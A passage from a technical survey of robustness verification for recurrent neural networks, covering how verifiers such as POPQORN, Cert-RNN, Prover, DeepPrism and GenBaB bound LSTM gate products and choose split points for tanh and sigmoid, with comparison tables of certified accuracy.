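Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The sigmoid's values lie between 0 and 1, so it works as a gate. The forget gate $\sigma(y^f)$ sets how much of the old cell state to keep, the input gate $\sigma(y^i)$ sets how much new content to add, and the output gate $\sigma(y^o)$ sets how much to pass on to the hidden state.

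Each hidden unit thus needs three products per timestep, one of the form $\sigma(x)\,y$ and two of the form $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$. A one-layer network with 32 units and 4 frames has up to 384 of them. Each product $h(x,y)$ depends on two numbers, so its graph is a surface over the rectangle formed by their two intervals. The linear envelope becomes a pair of planes:

$$A_L x + B_L y + C_L \;\le\; h(x,y) \;\le\; A_U x + B_U y + C_U .$$

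Bounding the two factors separately and multiplying their intervals gives much looser bounds than enclosing the product between two planes. For example, if $x$ and $y$ both lie between −1 and 1, then $\sigma(x)$ lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and interval multiplication bounds $\sigma(x)\,y$ between −0.73 and 0.73 for every $y$. The planes $0.5y - 0.23$ and $0.5y + 0.23$ (rounded) also enclose the product, but they are only 0.46 apart because they vary with $y$.

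No pair of upper and lower bounding planes can be closer together than 0.46 at the centre of this rectangle. The surface has height 0.73 at the corner $(1, 1)$ and −0.27 at $(-1, -1)$. A plane's height at the centre is the average of its heights at two opposite corners, so an upper plane must be at least 0.23 high there. By the same argument at the other two corners, a lower plane can be no higher than −0.23 at the centre.

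Ko and colleagues treated the search for each plane as a constrained optimisation problem, which POPQORN solves by gradient descent. The backward pass then uses the same sign rule as in a vanilla network. Substituting a plane for $\sigma(y^o)\tanh(s)$ gives one coefficient for $y^o$ and another for the cell state. The sign of the cell-state coefficient determines which planes replace the other two products. The remaining pre-activations are linear in the current frame and the previous hidden state. The previous cell state also remains, so the pass carries coefficients for both states back to the previous timestep. Finding the planes is the slow part because POPQORN needs a separate optimisation for each one.

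### Closed formulas for the planes

*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) replaced this search with formulas. Its verifier works forwards through the network with zonotopes. A zonotope describes a vector of uncertain numbers as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms $e_1, e_2, \dots$, each between −1 and 1. Neurons can share noise terms, which lets the verifier track how they vary together. Matrix multiplications change the weights without introducing error. Each nonlinear operation must be bounded between two parallel planes, and half the gap between them becomes the weight of a new noise term, so Du and colleagues tried to make that gap small.

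For tanh, Du and colleagues bound the function with the two tangents parallel to the chord between the interval's end-points. Over the interval from −1 to 1, the vertical gap between these lines is about 0.16, compared with 0.68 for DeepZ, an earlier zonotope verifier. CROWN's lines are also parallel over this interval and leave a gap of only 0.11, so the chord's slope is not always the best. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may not be the tightest.

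The coarse version of the bound on gate products encloses the sigmoid and the tanh separately, then encloses the product of the results, so three approximation errors add up. The full version encloses $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ directly, with nine cases that depend on the signs of the endpoints of the $x$ and $y$ intervals. For example, if both intervals are positive, the bounding planes are parallel to the two lines that join opposite corners of the surface.

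The next table compares the average certified $\ell_\infty$ radius and running time on MNIST LSTMs with 32 hidden units. Only one frame could change at a time, and an input's radius was the smallest over all its frames. Du and colleagues seem to use "layers" to mean timesteps.

| Layers | POPQORN | Coarse Cert-RNN | Full Cert-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0152 in 47 min | 0.0132 in 0.9 min | 0.0187 in 2.7 min |
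| 2 | 0.0147 in 150 min | 0.0132 in 2.5 min | 0.0176 in 8.4 min |
| 4 | 0.0093 in 552 min | 0.0071 in 7.6 min | 0.0095 in 29 min |
| 7 | 0.0054 in 1,523 min | 0.0031 in 21 min | 0.0056 in 91 min |

The coarse version was less precise than POPQORN on every network, so the full version's advantage in precision depends on bounding the product in one piece. That advantage was 23 per cent with one layer but only 4 per cent with seven, while the speedup stayed at about 17 to 19 times. On an LSTM that classified film reviews, POPQORN needed more than 24 hours to certify a single word.

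The gains in precision were larger for vanilla networks. The certified radius on a two-frame network with 32 hidden units rose from 0.0084 to 0.0157. Du and colleagues attribute such gains to the shared noise terms, and say POPQORN ignores correlations because it uses interval arithmetic. This explanation is not very convincing, because POPQORN's backward pass expresses each bound as a linear function of the frames, which also lets effects of the same input cancel. They also say POPQORN cannot handle changes to all frames at once, but Ko and colleagues' derivation covers that case.

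### Sampling, a linear program and a shift

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Ryou, Chen and colleagues, presents Prover, a verifier that uses a more general method. Like POPQORN, Prover propagates bounds backward, but it finds each bounding plane in two steps.

To find a lower plane, Prover first picks 100 random points in the rectangle. It then looks for the plane that lies below the surface at all of these points and has the smallest total vertical distance from the surface there. This is a linear program with only three unknowns, $A$, $B$ and $C$, which a solver handles quickly. But the plane may cut through the surface between the sampled points, and a certificate based on it could then be false.

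The second step shifts the plane to make it sound. Prover computes the exact minimum of

$$D(x,y) = \sigma(x)\tanh(y) - (Ax + By + C)$$

over the whole rectangle and adds it to $C$. If the plane rises above the surface anywhere, this minimum is negative and the plane moves down by just enough. A smooth function on a rectangle has its minimum at a corner, at a stationary point along an edge, or at a stationary point in the interior, where both derivatives are zero. With $p = \sigma(x)$ and $q = \tanh(y)$, the interior conditions are

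$$p(1-p)\,q = A, \qquad p\,(1-q^2) = B .$$

Eliminating $q$ leaves a polynomial equation in $p$,

$$p^4 - (2+B)\,p^3 + (1+2B)\,p^2 - B\,p - A^2 = 0,$$

with at most four solutions. The edges give simpler equations. Prover evaluates $D$ at each of these points and at the corners, and takes the smallest value. For $\sigma(x)\,y$ there is no interior minimum to check, because the surface is saddle-shaped everywhere. Upper planes work the same way with the signs reversed.

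Using more samples brings the plane closer to the one with the smallest average distance from the surface, but does not affect soundness, which depends only on the shift. On the seven-frame MNIST network used for the comparison with POPQORN, this version of Prover took 65 seconds per example to find the radius for the first frame, while POPQORN took 2,160 seconds.

### Blending several planes into one

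The plane closest to the surface is not always the best for the certificate. In the example above, the planes

$$0.5y + 0.23 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.23x + 0.27y + 0.24$$

are both valid upper bounds and have almost the same height at the centre, but one ignores $x$ and the other rises with it. As with the slope of a ReLU's lower line, the better choice depends on the rest of the network.

Ryou and colleagues therefore compute several candidates and let the margin decide. They cut the rectangle along each of its two diagonals, which gives four overlapping triangles. Sampling from each triangle and from the full rectangle yields five lower planes $L_0, \dots, L_4$ and five upper planes. Prover then uses the weighted average

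$$L(x,y) = \sum_{k=0}^{4} w_k\, L_k(x,y), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=0}^{4} w_k = 1 .$$

The blended plane is sound for a simple reason. If every candidate lies below the surface $h$ at a point, then

$$\sum_k w_k\,L_k(x,y) \;\le\; \sum_k w_k\,h(x,y) \;=\; h(x,y).$$

This argument needs nonnegative weights that sum to 1, which Prover guarantees by passing unrestricted numbers through the softmax function. It also needs every candidate to be valid over the whole rectangle, not just the part that supplied its samples. For example, $0.12x + 0.5y + 0.12$ is a valid upper plane for $\sigma(x)\,y$ on the half of the rectangle where $y \ge 0$. At $(-1,-1)$, however, its height is −0.5, below the product's value of −0.27, so Prover would have to raise it by 0.23 before using it in a blend.

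The weights start at random values. For each rival class, Prover computes the lower bound on the difference between the two scores, then uses gradient ascent to increase it by changing the weights of all the products in the network together. It stops when the bound becomes positive or after 100 rounds. Any intermediate weights give a valid bound, so stopping early is safe. (α-CROWN's optimisation of ReLU slopes is a special case of this idea, since a line of slope $\alpha$ is a blend of the lines with slopes 0 and 1.)

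Ryou and colleagues illustrate the method with a single cell that has one input $x$ between −1.2 and 1.2 and two hidden units that serve as class scores. With single planes, the lower bound on the difference between the scores is −0.11, which is too low to certify the cell. Blending raises the bound to 0.01, which certifies the cell but is still fairly loose, since the true minimum is about 0.10. For one of the units, the five lower candidates included only two distinct planes, to which the optimiser gave total weights of 0.31 and 0.69.

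They also tested the method on LSTMs trained on MNIST, allowing each coordinate of every frame to change by up to 0.01. The table shows what percentage of 100 correctly classified images Prover certified.

| Frames | Hidden units | Layers | Single planes | Blended planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89 | 91 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73 | 92 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65 | 95 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 92 | 93 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95 | 95 |
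| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56 | 63 |

Blending helped most in networks of stacked LSTMs, where each layer reads the hidden states of the one below. Ryou and colleagues suggest that extra layers give the optimiser more planes to adjust, while with fixed planes the extra error propagates. Going from 4 to 7 frames still reduced the blended result from 91 to 63 per cent, so better planes did not stop relaxation error from accumulating over time.

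### Certifying speech classifiers

Prover was the first verifier to certify LSTM speech classifiers. These systems convert the sound wave into a list of frequency intensities before passing it to the network. The conversion uses squares and logarithms, so Prover also bounds these functions above and below with lines. It has to keep the lower bound on each square positive, because the logarithm is defined only for positive numbers.

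Ryou and colleagues tested Prover on a network that recognises spoken digits, with two LSTM layers of 32 units and about 15 frames per recording. Using single planes, Prover certified 86 per cent of 100 recordings at a perturbation of −90 decibels and 70 per cent at −80. Replacing the linear bounds on squares and logarithms with plain intervals reduced these figures to 61 and 20 per cent. At −70 decibels, blending doubled the number of certificates.

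A harder test used a network with two layers of 50 units to distinguish 35 spoken words. Blended planes certified 75 per cent of recordings at −110 decibels and 46 per cent at −100.

The perturbations are tiny. The decibel figure compares the largest change to any sample of the sound wave with the loudest sample, so −80 means one ten-thousandth of the peak and −100 means one hundred-thousandth. A standard 16-bit recording at full volume has steps of about −90 decibels, so the certificates for the 35-word network cover changes smaller than the rounding in such a file. The certificates showed that a complete speech classifier could be verified, but they offer hardly any protection against an attacker.

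### Choosing the tilt

*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changed the rule for choosing each plane. Its verifier, DeepPrism, uses the solid enclosed by the two planes and the four vertical walls through the rectangle's edges. The volume of this solid is the rectangle's area times the gap between the planes at the rectangle's centre. In the running example, the volume is $4 \times 0.46$, or about 1.85.

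DeepPrism tries to make both the volume and the surface area small. The exact surface area involves square roots, so Lin and colleagues replace it with a quantity that a linear program can handle. For each plane, they add up how far its height at each of the four corners differs from its height at the centre. They then minimise

$$0.674 \times (\text{gap at the centre}) \;+\; 0.326 \times (\text{sum over all eight corners}).$$

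They found the weight 0.674 by trying values in steps of 0.001 and keeping the one with the best average margin. They interpret it as a slight preference for volume, but one term is a single height and the other a sum of eight distances, so the two weights are hard to compare.

Minimising the volume between the upper and lower planes gives the same planes as finding each one separately, because the volume is a term that depends only on the upper plane minus a term that depends only on the lower plane, and no constraint connects the two. The sum over the corners separates in the same way. This contradicts Lin and colleagues, who criticise Prover for finding the planes separately and say that minimising the volume links them. Minimising the volume is also equivalent to Prover's aim of minimising the average distance from the surface, except that Prover estimates this average from random points.

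DeepPrism adds a surface-area term, which affects the tilt. Both upper planes in the example above have nearly the same height at the centre, so volume hardly distinguishes between them, and in Prover the choice of tilt can depend on the random sample. The corner distances add up to 2.0 for the first plane and 1.08 for the second, so DeepPrism would choose the second.

Lin and colleagues compared DeepPrism with Prover and RNN-Guard. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) had developed RNN-Guard, which uses a variant of the zonotope, as a certified defence against attacks that change many frames. All three verifiers used single planes in the comparison, so Prover ran without its blending. Lin and colleagues used up to 100 randomly chosen MNIST images, skipped any that the network misclassified, and counted any run longer than 120 seconds as a failure. The table gives the certified accuracy in per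 cent at $\varepsilon = 0.012$.

| Frames | Hidden units | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53 | 81 | 88 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

DeepPrism nearly doubled Prover's result on the first network and almost quadrupled it with 7 frames, while taking about 0.3 seconds more per image. The improvement was much smaller on other data. DeepPrism's certified accuracy was at most 3 percentage points above Prover's on the two speech datasets, and 1 to 11 points above it on film reviews.

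The choice of plane also matters less once a verifier blends several planes. Lin and colleagues found that multi-plane versions of Prover and DeepPrism gave similar results, with DeepPrism slightly ahead but slower. They think gradient descent on the blending weights makes up for worse initial planes. This fits the idea that tilt is the main issue, since blending also adjusts the tilt.

They then tested different ways of dividing the rectangle. The next table shows DeepPrism's certified accuracy with blended planes at the larger radius $\varepsilon = 0.020$, for networks with 4 frames and 32 hidden units.

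| Division | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 triangles | 23 | 20 | 9 |
| 4 rectangles | 23 | 54 | 15 |
| 9 rectangles | 23 | 57 | 15 |
| 16 rectangles | 23 | 64 | 15 |

For the two-layer network, replacing four triangles with four rectangles added 34 percentage points and took almost no extra time. Going from 4 to 16 rectangles added another 10 points and increased the reported time from about 22 to 38 seconds. The other two networks gained nothing from finer divisions at this radius, although at a radius of 0.017 the three-layer network rose from 33 per cent with 4 rectangles to 46 per cent with 16.

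The figure of 38 seconds may be too low. The times reported for 16 rectangles on the two-layer network match those for 4 rectangles on a 128-unit network to the hundredth of a second at all six radii, which looks like a copying error. On the other MNIST networks, using 16 rectangles instead of 4 multiplied the time by 2.3 to 2.6, and a similar increase here would give about 50 seconds.

### One blended bound or several sub-problems

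Prover and DeepPrism both divide rectangles into smaller regions, but use these only to supply candidate planes. The verifier blends the candidates into one lower and one upper plane for the whole rectangle, which leaves a single problem to certify. Neither method splits the problem into cases, although Ryou and colleagues describe their refinement as splitting.

A case split makes each region a separate sub-problem with its own planes. Suppose the verifier splits the rectangle for $\sigma(x)\,y$ at $y = 0$. On the branch with $y \ge 0$, it can use the upper plane $0.12x + 0.5y + 0.12$ without raising it to cover negative $y$. With a matching lower plane, the gap at the centre of this branch is about 0.23, half the original 0.46. The gap on the other branch is the same. Blending can choose a better tilt, but it can't reduce the gap at the centre of the rectangle below 0.46, however many candidates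 it uses. This is because a blend of planes that are valid over the whole rectangle is also valid over the whole rectangle, and any such pair of upper and lower planes is at least 0.46 apart at the centre. GenBaB and Lin and Hong's method use case splits instead of blending, and GenBaB's developers compared it with Prover on LSTMs.

Case splits can keep reducing the error as the regions shrink. But in the one-layer network with 384 products, splitting every rectangle into four could create $4^{384}$ sub-problems, while blending five lower and five upper planes for each product adds only 3,840 weights to optimise.

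## Choosing where to split tanh and sigmoid, 2020 to 2025

Splitting a ReLU's pre-activation interval at zero, where the function has its kink, makes its linear bounds exact. Tanh and sigmoid have no kink to split at, and because they are curved, their linear bounds remain inexact after any split.

For a narrow interval of width $w$ around a point $m$, the chord and the tangent at the midpoint are about

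$$\tfrac18\,|\sigma''(m)|\,w^2$$

apart, so halving the interval divides the gap by roughly four. The factor $\sigma''$, the second derivative, measures how strongly the function curves. For tanh it is 0 at zero, reaches its largest size of 0.77 at ±0.66, and falls to 0.14 at ±2. An interval of width 0.4 therefore has a gap of about 0.015 around 0.66 but only 0.003 around 2.

The same calculations apply to sigmoid, because $\text{sigmoid}(x) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh(x/2)$. The sigmoid graph is twice as wide as the tanh graph and half as high, so the sigmoid envelope over the interval from −4 to 4 has the same area as the tanh envelope from −2 to 2.

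### VeriNet's lines and split point

Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, presented VeriNet, an early verifier that splits S-shaped activations. They first worked out which valid lines enclose the smallest area. When the interval lies above zero, CROWN allows any tangent as the upper line, and the best choice is the tangent at the interval's midpoint. When the interval crosses zero and the chord is not valid, the midpoint tangent also encloses less area than CROWN's line from the left end-point, provided the tangent stays above the curve. In all other cases CROWN's upper line is already the best. The lower line follows the mirror image of these rules. The difference matters most for lopsided intervals that cross zero. For tanh over the interval from −1 to 3, CROWN's lines enclose an area of 3.02 and VeriNet's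 enclose 2.58.

If the bounds fail to certify an input, VeriNet asks a linear-programming solver for a possible counterexample and uses gradient descent to turn it into a real one. If that also fails, it splits the neuron whose relaxation error does the most damage to the class scores. An error that lowers the predicted class's score counts once for every rival still in contention, because removing it helps against all of them. VeriNet splits a ReLU at zero and an S-shaped neuron at the point $p$ where the output is halfway between its two extremes:

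$$\sigma(p) = \frac{\sigma(l) + \sigma(u)}{2}.$$

The method adds the branch condition to the linear program and recomputes the bounds of all later layers. It is sound for ReLU, tanh and sigmoid but complete only for ReLU.

On MNIST networks with 3,000 sigmoid or tanh neurons, VeriNet certified significantly more images than DeepPoly, a verifier that does not split. Henriksen and Lomuscio think VeriNet's better bounding lines were the most likely reason.

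### Where a cut removes the most area

VeriNet's lines can be used to compare split points. Over the interval from −2 to 2, the upper line for tanh starts at the left end-point, touches the curve near 0.77 and has slope 0.58. At zero, its height is $-0.964 + 2 \times 0.5815 = 0.199$. The lower line is parallel and has height −0.199 at zero, so the area between the lines is $4 \times 0.398 = 1.59$.

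After a cut at zero, the right branch runs from 0 to 2. Its upper line is the tangent at 1, and its lower line is the chord. The area between them is the width times the difference in height at the midpoint:

$$2 \times \left(\tanh 1 - \frac{\tanh 0 + \tanh 2}{2}\right) = 2 \times (0.762 - 0.482) = 0.56.$$

The left branch has the same area, so the total is 1.12, or 30 per cent less than before the cut.

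On a short interval from $-a$ to $a$, tanh is close to $x - x^3/3$, and the areas have simple formulas. Without a cut, the upper line touches the curve at $a/2$ and lies

$$\tfrac13\left(x - \tfrac a2\right)^2 (x + a)$$

above it. At zero this is $a^3/12$. The gap between the two parallel lines is twice that, and multiplying by the width $2a$ gives an area of $a^4/3$. A cut at zero leaves a height difference of $a^3/8$ on each branch, so the total area is $2 \times a \times a^3/8 = a^4/4$. This is a reduction of 25 per cent.

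For a cut at $ca$ with $c$ between 0 and ½, the chord is still a valid upper line on the left branch. The two areas add up to

$$\frac{a^4}{8}\left[(1-c)(1+c)^3 + (1+c)(1-c)^3\right] = \frac{a^4}{4}\,(1 - c^4).$$

This falls as $c$ grows, so zero is the worst cut in the middle half of the interval. Beyond ½ the chord would cut through the curve, and the left branch needs a touching line instead. The total becomes

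$$\frac{a^4}{12}\left(4 - 2c - 3c^2 + 4c^3 + c^4\right).$$

Setting the derivative of the area to zero gives $2c^3 + 6c^2 - 3c - 1 = 0$, with the solution $c \approx 0.63$. The area there is about $0.226\,a^4$, a reduction of 32 per cent. By symmetry, a cut at $-0.63a$ gives the same area. Tanh is almost straight near zero and curves most towards the ends of a short interval, so it helps to cut off one of those ends.

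Once a symmetric interval extends beyond about ±1.8, zero becomes the best cut again. The next table gives the total area for three tanh intervals.

| Interval | No cut | Cut at zero | Cut at VeriNet's point | Cut at the midpoint | Best cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15, near ±0.6 |
| −2 to 2 | 1.59 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12, at 0 |
| −1 to 3 | 2.58 | 1.30 | 1.14 | 0.39 | 0.39, near 1.05 |

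The choice matters far more for the lopsided interval. A cut at zero leaves a branch from 0 to 3, which contains both the steep and the flat part of the curve, and no straight line fits both well. VeriNet cuts at 0.12, which has almost the same problem. The midpoint of the interval is close to the best cut.

### Why a smaller area can give a worse bound

Total area is only a rough guide, partly because both branches need a certificate. On the short symmetric interval, the cut that minimises total area, at $0.63a$, leaves one branch with 65 per cent of the original area and the other with 3 per cent. A cut at zero leaves 37.5 per cent on each. The average gap on the worse branch is $0.125\,a^3$ for the cut at zero and $0.132\,a^3$ for the cut at $0.63a$. If the larger branch fails, the cut with the smaller total area is therefore the worse choice.

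The effect of a relaxation on the output bound also depends on the rest of the network. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two sigmoid neurons whose pre-activations lie between −2 and 2. The area-minimising lines give a lower bound of −0.079 on the lead. The tangents at the two end-points enclose about six times the area but give a lower bound of 0.177, which is enough for a certificate. These flatter tangents stay within the sigmoid's true range of 0.12 to 0.88, while the area-minimising lines run from 0.06 to 0.94.

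They also compared, on 20 networks, three verifiers with different rules for choosing lines. VeriNet certified the largest average radius on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other 7, usually by a margin of about 1 per cent or less. No rule that treats neurons one at a time was best on every network.

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, used failed proofs instead of a general rule to choose where to split. When the solver proposes a counterexample in which a neuron has input $p$ but its output $q$ differs from $\sigma(p)$, their method adds a bound made of two line segments that meet on the curve at $p$ and exclude the false point $(p, q)$. The solver then considers two cases, one for each segment. The method adds at most 30 such bounds in the first round and doubles the limit in each subsequent round.

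This refines the envelope only where its looseness affected the proof. However, one of their reported results is probably wrong. They reported 96 certificates out of 100 for a sigmoid network, but later attacks on that network showed that at most 92 images could be robust. If the two experiments used the same images, at least four certificates are false.

### GenBaB's table of split points

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended splitting to almost any function a network might contain. Its framework, GenBaB, is part of α,β-CROWN. The paper developed from a workshop paper, *Formal Verification for Neural Networks with General Nonlinearities via Branch-and-Bound* (2023), and the final version appeared at the TACAS conference in 2025.

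GenBaB starts with optimised linear bounds. If they don't certify the input, it begins a branch-and-bound search in which each step chooses a neuron and a split point. For an activation $\sigma$ with interval $[l, u]$, the split point $p$ minimises the total area of the envelopes on the two branches:

$$P(p) = \int_l^p \left(h_U^{(1)}(v) - h_L^{(1)}(v)\right) dv + \int_p^u \left(h_U^{(2)}(v) - h_L^{(2)}(v)\right) dv .$$

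Here $h_L^{(1)}$ and $h_U^{(1)}$ are the lower and upper lines on the left branch, and $h_L^{(2)}$ and $h_U^{(2)}$ are those on the right. Each line depends on $p$, so moving the split point changes the lines as well as the limits of integration. (Lin and Hong adopted this objective for recurrent networks in 2026.) A similar idea already existed in global optimisation. For products of three variables, *On branching-point selection for trilinear monomials in spatial branch-and-bound* (2017) picks the point that minimises the total volume of the two branches' relaxations.

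Minimising the area during the search would take too long, so GenBaB does it in advance. It stores the best split point for each of the about half a million intervals with end-points between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01. During verification, it uses the point stored for the nearest interval, or the midpoint of the actual interval if the stored point falls outside it. Rounding to the nearest entry cannot make a certificate false, because the two branches cover the whole interval wherever the split falls.

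The table took 49 seconds to compute for sigmoid networks and 55 seconds for tanh networks, and the same table can be used for every input to a model. Functions with two inputs have four interval end-points, so GenBaB uses steps of 0.1 for them. Even so, the table for multiplication takes up 800 megabytes, compared with 4 megabytes for a function with one input. For LSTMs, computing the table took almost 13 minutes.

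### Estimating the gain from each neuron

To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates each candidate's new bounds with a shortcut. Let $v$ be a neuron's pre-activation. Once the backward pass has reached this neuron, the bound on branch $k$ has the form

$$\text{lead} \;\ge\; A_k\, v + (\text{terms from other neurons}) .$$

GenBaB has already computed linear functions of the inputs that bound $v$ from below and above, which it used to find the interval $[l, u]$. It reuses one of them, chosen by the usual sign rule, instead of continuing layer by layer to the inputs. The dual-norm formula then gives an estimated margin for each branch. In an unrolled recurrent network, this shortcut skips all the earlier timesteps.

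BaBSR, the older score for ReLU neurons, counts only a split's effect at the neuron and omits the term $A_k v$. This omission matters more for smooth activations, because a split changes the slopes of the lines, which appear in that term, as well as their intercepts.

After a split, GenBaB follows β-CROWN: it enforces the branch condition with Lagrange multipliers and keeps the old intervals of the other neurons. An example with two tanh neurons shows what keeping them can cost. Let the input $x$ range from −2 to 2, and let the predicted class lead by

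$$\tanh(x + 0.5) - \tanh(x) + 0.2 .$$

The true minimum is 0.22. Without splitting, even the best lines give a lower bound of −0.08. If the verifier splits $\tanh(x)$ at zero and recomputes both neurons' intervals, the bounds rise to 0.14 on the positive branch and 0.16 on the negative one, which completes the proof. If it keeps the old interval for $\tanh(x+0.5)$, the bound on the positive branch stays at −0.08. It then has to split that neuron too, and a split at zero raises the bound to 0.03.

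### Splitting the inputs of LSTM products

In an LSTM, a single value can feed several nonlinear functions. The cell state, for example, enters both a tanh and the next timestep's product with the forget gate. GenBaB therefore splits the interval of the shared value, so one split tightens the envelopes of both functions.

GenBaB treats sigmoid, tanh and plain multiplication as separate operations. For a product $xy$ with $x$ between $\underline x$ and $\overline x$ and $y$ between $\underline y$ and $\overline y$, two lower planes leave equally little volume:

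$$\underline y\,x + \underline x\,y - \underline x\,\underline y \qquad \text{and} \qquad \overline y\,x + \overline x\,y - \overline x\,\overline y .$$

The verifier blends the two lower planes with optimised weights, much as Prover blends its candidate planes, and does the same with the upper planes. At the centre of the rectangle, the gap between the best upper and lower planes is half the rectangle's area. Halving the interval of $y$ therefore halves this gap on both branches, and for a product alone the midpoint is the best place to split.

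A cell state feeds both tanh and the product with the forget gate, so the best split point has to suit both. GenBaB adds up the looseness of the bounds on all the functions that the cell state feeds. One of Shi and colleagues' illustrations shows a split at 0.86. The sum is somewhat arbitrary, because it adds a volume for the product to an area for tanh. If the forget gate's interval is wide, the product gets more weight in the sum, regardless of how much it affects the class scores.

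### Results on LSTMs

Shi and colleagues compared GenBaB with Prover on the seven-frame MNIST LSTM with 32 hidden units, which had been the hardest of Prover's main test networks. They also trained two LSTMs on CIFAR-10 images cut into four patches. For the CIFAR-10 networks, they removed images that plain CROWN could certify or an attack could break, then kept the first 100. Each search ran for up to 300 seconds on one graphics card. The ceiling on certified images is the number for which attacks found no counterexample.

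| Network | Radius | Prover | Optimised bounds, no splits | GenBaB | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 frames, 32 units | 0.01 | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 32 units | 1/255 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 64 units | 1/255 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

On the MNIST network, optimised bounds certified 19 more images than Prover, and splitting added only 2 more. The gain over Prover is surprising because Prover encloses each gate product in one piece, while α,β-CROWN encloses the gates and the multiplication separately, which would normally be looser. Optimising all the lines and planes for the final margin apparently outweighed this looseness. Shi and colleagues say their splitting could be combined with tighter envelopes designed for recurrent networks, but they did not test this.

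Splitting increased the number of certified images proportionally more on the two CIFAR-10 networks than on MNIST, by a quarter on one and by more than half on the other. But it settled only about 5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images that the optimised bounds had left undecided, compared with 2 out of 16 (12.5 per cent) on MNIST.

### Results on feed-forward networks

The gains were much larger on feed-forward CIFAR-10 networks with sigmoid or tanh. Shi and colleagues trained these networks to resist attacks and selected 100 images for each in the same way. They also tested simpler versions of GenBaB to find out which components mattered. In the next table, "old score" means a generalised form of BaBSR.

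| Network | No splits | Old score, midpoint | New score, midpoint | New score, optimised point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sigmoid, 6 layers of 100 | 43 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| Sigmoid, 6 layers of 200 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Tanh, 4 layers of 100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh, 6 layers of 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

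Splitting more than doubled the number of certificates on the first sigmoid network and nearly doubled it on the first tanh network. Most of the improvement came from the new score. On the six-layer sigmoid network with 100 neurons per layer, splitting added only one certificate with the old score and 20 with the new one.

The optimised split points never added more than one certificate per network. The areas above suggest why. For tanh, the midpoint is the best split point on wide symmetric intervals and nearly the best on the lopsided one. On short intervals, it leaves a little more total area but divides it more evenly. The optimised points helped more with other functions, adding between three and eight certificates on networks with GeLU, a smooth function that resembles ReLU.

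Splitting helped less on eight older MNIST networks with sigmoid or tanh. Plain CROWN certified 371 of 800 images in total. Optimising its bounding lines raised this to 553, and adding splitting raised it to 585. On two of the networks, splitting certified no additional images. Shi and colleagues think the initial bounds on these two were too loose, possibly because the networks had not been trained for robustness. Splitting can close a small shortfall in the margin within 300 seconds, but a large one may need far more branches than the verifier can examine in that time.

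### Better envelopes or more splits

Counts like these favour better envelopes somewhat, because the verifier optimises its lines first and tries splitting only on the images that remain. Even so, there is a good reason to start with the lines. If the lead depends on a single tanh neuron plus a linear term in the same pre-activation, the best line already gives the exact minimum, and a split cannot improve it. Splits become necessary when several neurons depend on the same inputs and their envelopes allow combinations of values that the network cannot produce, as in the example with two tanh neurons. No choice of lines could certify that example. (Not every tool optimises its lines for smooth functions. In 2026, LeCates and Wu's propagator did so for ReLU but used fixed lines for sigmoid.)

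Splitting is especially effective for ReLU because each piece can then be bounded exactly, as Shi and colleagues' tests on vision transformers show. These image classifiers contain ReLU as well as products, quotients and exponentials. Without splitting, the optimised bounds certified between 1 and 11 images on each of four transformers. Splitting only the ReLU neurons raised this to between 47 and 70. Allowing splits of the other functions as well added only one or two images per network.

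An LSTM has no ReLU neurons to split. The MNIST network has 896 gate pre-activations over its seven frames, and some error remains after each split. GenBaB also does not update the intervals at later timesteps after a split, so it misses some of the improvement an early split could bring. Any of these could explain the small gains on LSTMs. Shi and colleagues did not test these explanations separately, and they ran no tests on vanilla recurrent networks, which have no products to relax.

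## Splitting selected hidden neurons of a recurrent network, 2026

In June 2026, Lin and Hong published a splitting method designed specifically for recurrent networks. It splits a few hidden neurons, starting with the earliest, and recomputes every later interval after each split. GenBaB, in contrast, treats an unrolled recurrent network like any other network and keeps the old intervals at later timesteps after a split. Lin and Hong's method takes its bounds from POPQORN, so any gain over POPQORN has to come from the splits. Their program, ZeroSplitVerifier, is public.

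### The procedure

For one input and one perturbation radius, the method works as follows:

1. Compute all pre-activation intervals and the margin as POPQORN does. If the margin is positive, the input is certified.
2. Otherwise, list every cross-zero neuron at every timestep and score each by its attribution, an estimate of how much it contributes to the predicted class's score.
3. Keep the neurons with the largest scores, ignoring the sign, and sort them by timestep.
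4. Split the earliest neuron on this list that still crosses zero.
5. On each branch, recompute the intervals of all later timesteps and then the output bounds.
6. If both margins are positive, stop with a certificate. Otherwise return to step 4 with the narrowed intervals, until the search reaches its depth limit.

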